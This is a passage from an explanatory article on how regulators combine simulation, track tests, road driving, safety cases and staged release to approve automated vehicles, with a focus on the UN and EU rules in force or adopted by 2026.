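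An easier way to shorten a test is to accept less confidence in the result. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, and according to the paper, the level in the standard's example is 67 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would take about four times as many miles. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, proposes about as much test driving for Level 3 systems as for today's Level 2 systems. The usual calculation would require an impractical distance, so the proposal depends heavily on evidence other than test driving.

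### The UN's assessment method

The UN's vehicle forum, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires several kinds of assessment, known as pillars, built around a catalogue of scenarios. Regulators have not adopted a formula for combining simulated and road evidence.

| Part of the assessment | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Familiar situations that a developer forgot to test |
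| Simulation | Failures in rare combinations, or in cases too dangerous to stage |
| Track tests | Faults in real sensors and brakes, and errors in the simulator |
| Road tests | Trouble with traffic rules and with people who follow no script |
| Audit | Poor procedures, such as releasing an update without checking its side effects |
| In-service monitoring | Rare failures, and changes in traffic after approval |

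Waymo's school-bus fault shows why the last row matters, since monitoring found it only after release.

The different types of evidence are also less independent than their number suggests. If engineers choose both the simulations and the track tests from one scenario catalogue, neither will cover a situation the catalogue omits. Road driving and monitoring are the main ways to discover the omission.

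### What makes a simulator acceptable?

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives guidance on three dangerous motorway scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle. Its reference driver model helps define which collisions the system must avoid. Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for cases that are hard to stage, if they show that its results agree with physical tests. Approval still involves tests on a track and on public roads.

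*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in set areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The manufacturer must derive scenarios from the operational design domain, using data and expert knowledge. The scenarios must cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and component failures. Their parameters should not be limited to values already in a database, which is sensible because the ranges in scenario libraries are often too narrow.

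A simulator has to satisfy the approval authority on five properties:

| Property | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | That the people running it have the right training and experience |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits this system and its operating conditions |

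The assessment also has to set out where the simulator's results are valid. The regulation doesn't set a single error limit for all simulators, which leaves much to the authority's judgement.

Under the 2022 text, simulation "shall not be a substitute" for the listed physical tests. These tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and harmless objects such as a small branch, for which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s². On the road, the authority checks how the car responds to roadworks and to officers' stop signals. Waymo later issued recalls involving faults in both kinds of response, which a few successful drives would not necessarily have exposed.

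The manufacturer also has to show that the system will not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

ISO 34502, a voluntary standard, provides a method for choosing scenarios in which a collision is reasonably foreseeable and a competent, careful driver could prevent it. The scenarios cover problems with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. The standard also includes guidance on validating virtual test platforms, but meeting the standard does not amount to legal approval.

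### The rules in December 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems. They require audited safety management, credible test environments and monitoring after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum adopted two instruments because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. The one that the United States and China can use calls for virtual, track and real-world testing (UNECE, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale (UNECE, 2026).

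UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185, since new regulations of that kind usually take about six months to enter into force. The global technical regulation is not directly binding on any country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, and gives written reasons if it decides against adoption.

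| Rules | Status in December 2026 | May simulation replace road tests? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | No, it adds to track and road tests |
| UN global technical regulation | Adopted, awaiting national action | No, it is one of three required kinds of test |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, expected to take effect in January 2027 | No, it follows the same method |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | No, the authority must carry out or witness physical tests |
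| United States | No federal approval before sale | No federal rule requires or forbids it |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules still to come | The act doesn't settle the question |
| China | Mandatory standard awaiting approval in June 2026 | Apparently not, since it builds on the UN pillars |

Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the EU's March amendment removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking. Valet parking is a sensible place to start, because cars in a car park move slowly and encounter few kinds of road.

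In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which cover equipment and crash protection rather than driving skill. Federal law therefore lets a developer rely on simulation as much as it likes, though states may set their own conditions. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of the federal standards apply to unusual designs, including automated vehicles. NHTSA acts mainly after deployment, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In 2026 it asked to extend crash reporting for three years, with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

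Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with regulations and guidance to supply the detail.

China helped to draft the global regulation. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China's own standard adds standardised test scenarios to the UN method. The standard will also contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Common scenarios make manufacturers easier to compare, but they also give every manufacturer the same list to prepare for.

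Much of the UN method still needs interpretation. UNECE's June *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. UNECE was also drafting guidance on what evidence authorities should expect. The motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

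### The safety case

The UN rules combine simulated and road evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to release. The global regulation uses a safety case instead of a single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence behind those arguments.

One claim might be that the car never drives into water it can't cross. The argument could be that its sensors detect deep water in time to stop at every permitted speed. The evidence might include simulated floods, track tests with real water and a comparison between the two. Before Waymo's flood recall, an assessor reading this could have asked whether the tests included a road with a 40 mph limit. Setting out the claim, argument and evidence makes such a gap easier to spot, but doesn't ensure that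 an assessor will check for it.

A safety case can include statistical results as evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference and finds that it could make the required testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. But dividing the argument into separate claims doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the conclusion depends on 20 independent claims, each 99 percent certain, the chance that all of them are true is 82 percent.

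The developer writes the safety case and wants approval, so it has little incentive to look for weaknesses. Under the EU rules, the authority makes spot checks, inspects confidential analyses and tests the car. It also audits the company's safety management and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. These checks are useful, but the authority can't repeat billions of simulated miles, and it may have fewer specialists than the company.

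### Releasing cars in stages

None of this supplies the tens or hundreds of millions of miles needed for the statistics. Developers usually respond with staged release, accumulating some of those miles while carrying early passengers. A developer might begin with trained operators on board, remove them in a small area, then add more cars, faster roads and worse weather. The cars' record has to meet a target at each stage before the next begins.

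At first, the vehicles have driven too few miles to provide much evidence that their death rate is low. After 10 million miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is still 30 deaths per 100 million miles, 27 times the human rate. The early stages of approval therefore depend almost entirely on simulation, track tests and design evidence. Later, the miles accumulate quickly. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take about four months to drive the 69 million miles in Zhao and colleagues' example. Its software would probably change in that time, though.

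Each expansion also needs some new evidence, and the 80 percent example shows how many miles a little doubt can add.

The main objection is that the public bears part of the testing risk. Pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, do not choose to take that risk. A fatal fault may also go unnoticed until it kills someone. Stopping the fleet at the first death limits the harm only partly, because many cars share the same software and could fail on the same day. It also does not prevent injuries that may occur before then.

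Supporters reply that delay also leads to deaths if the system is safer than human drivers. If cars half as deadly as human drivers had done all American driving in 2013, about 16,000 fewer people would have died. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than expected from its benchmark for human drivers. If regulators had required statistical proof about deaths before allowing any public service, most of that reduction would not have happened.

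This reply is much stronger for large fleets than for small ones. A fleet of 100 cars driving 22 million miles a year would prevent about one death every eight years if it were half as deadly as human drivers, so delaying such a pilot would directly cause few deaths. The delay would cause many more only if it also postponed widespread use, and nobody can say by how much it would. If a year's delay to the pilot postponed national use by a year, about 16,000 more people would die, but if it postponed national use by a day, about 45 would.

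The reply also depends on the assumption that the car is safer, which the pilot is supposed to test. Waymo's record supports that assumption for its own cars on surface streets, but not for a new developer's cars when the developer has a good simulator and few road miles.

A cautious regulator could accept a small pilot and tie each increase in fleet size to the evidence so far. The developer would have to publish the targets and the conditions for stopping before each stage. Otherwise, the developer could respond to a bad result by extending the test.
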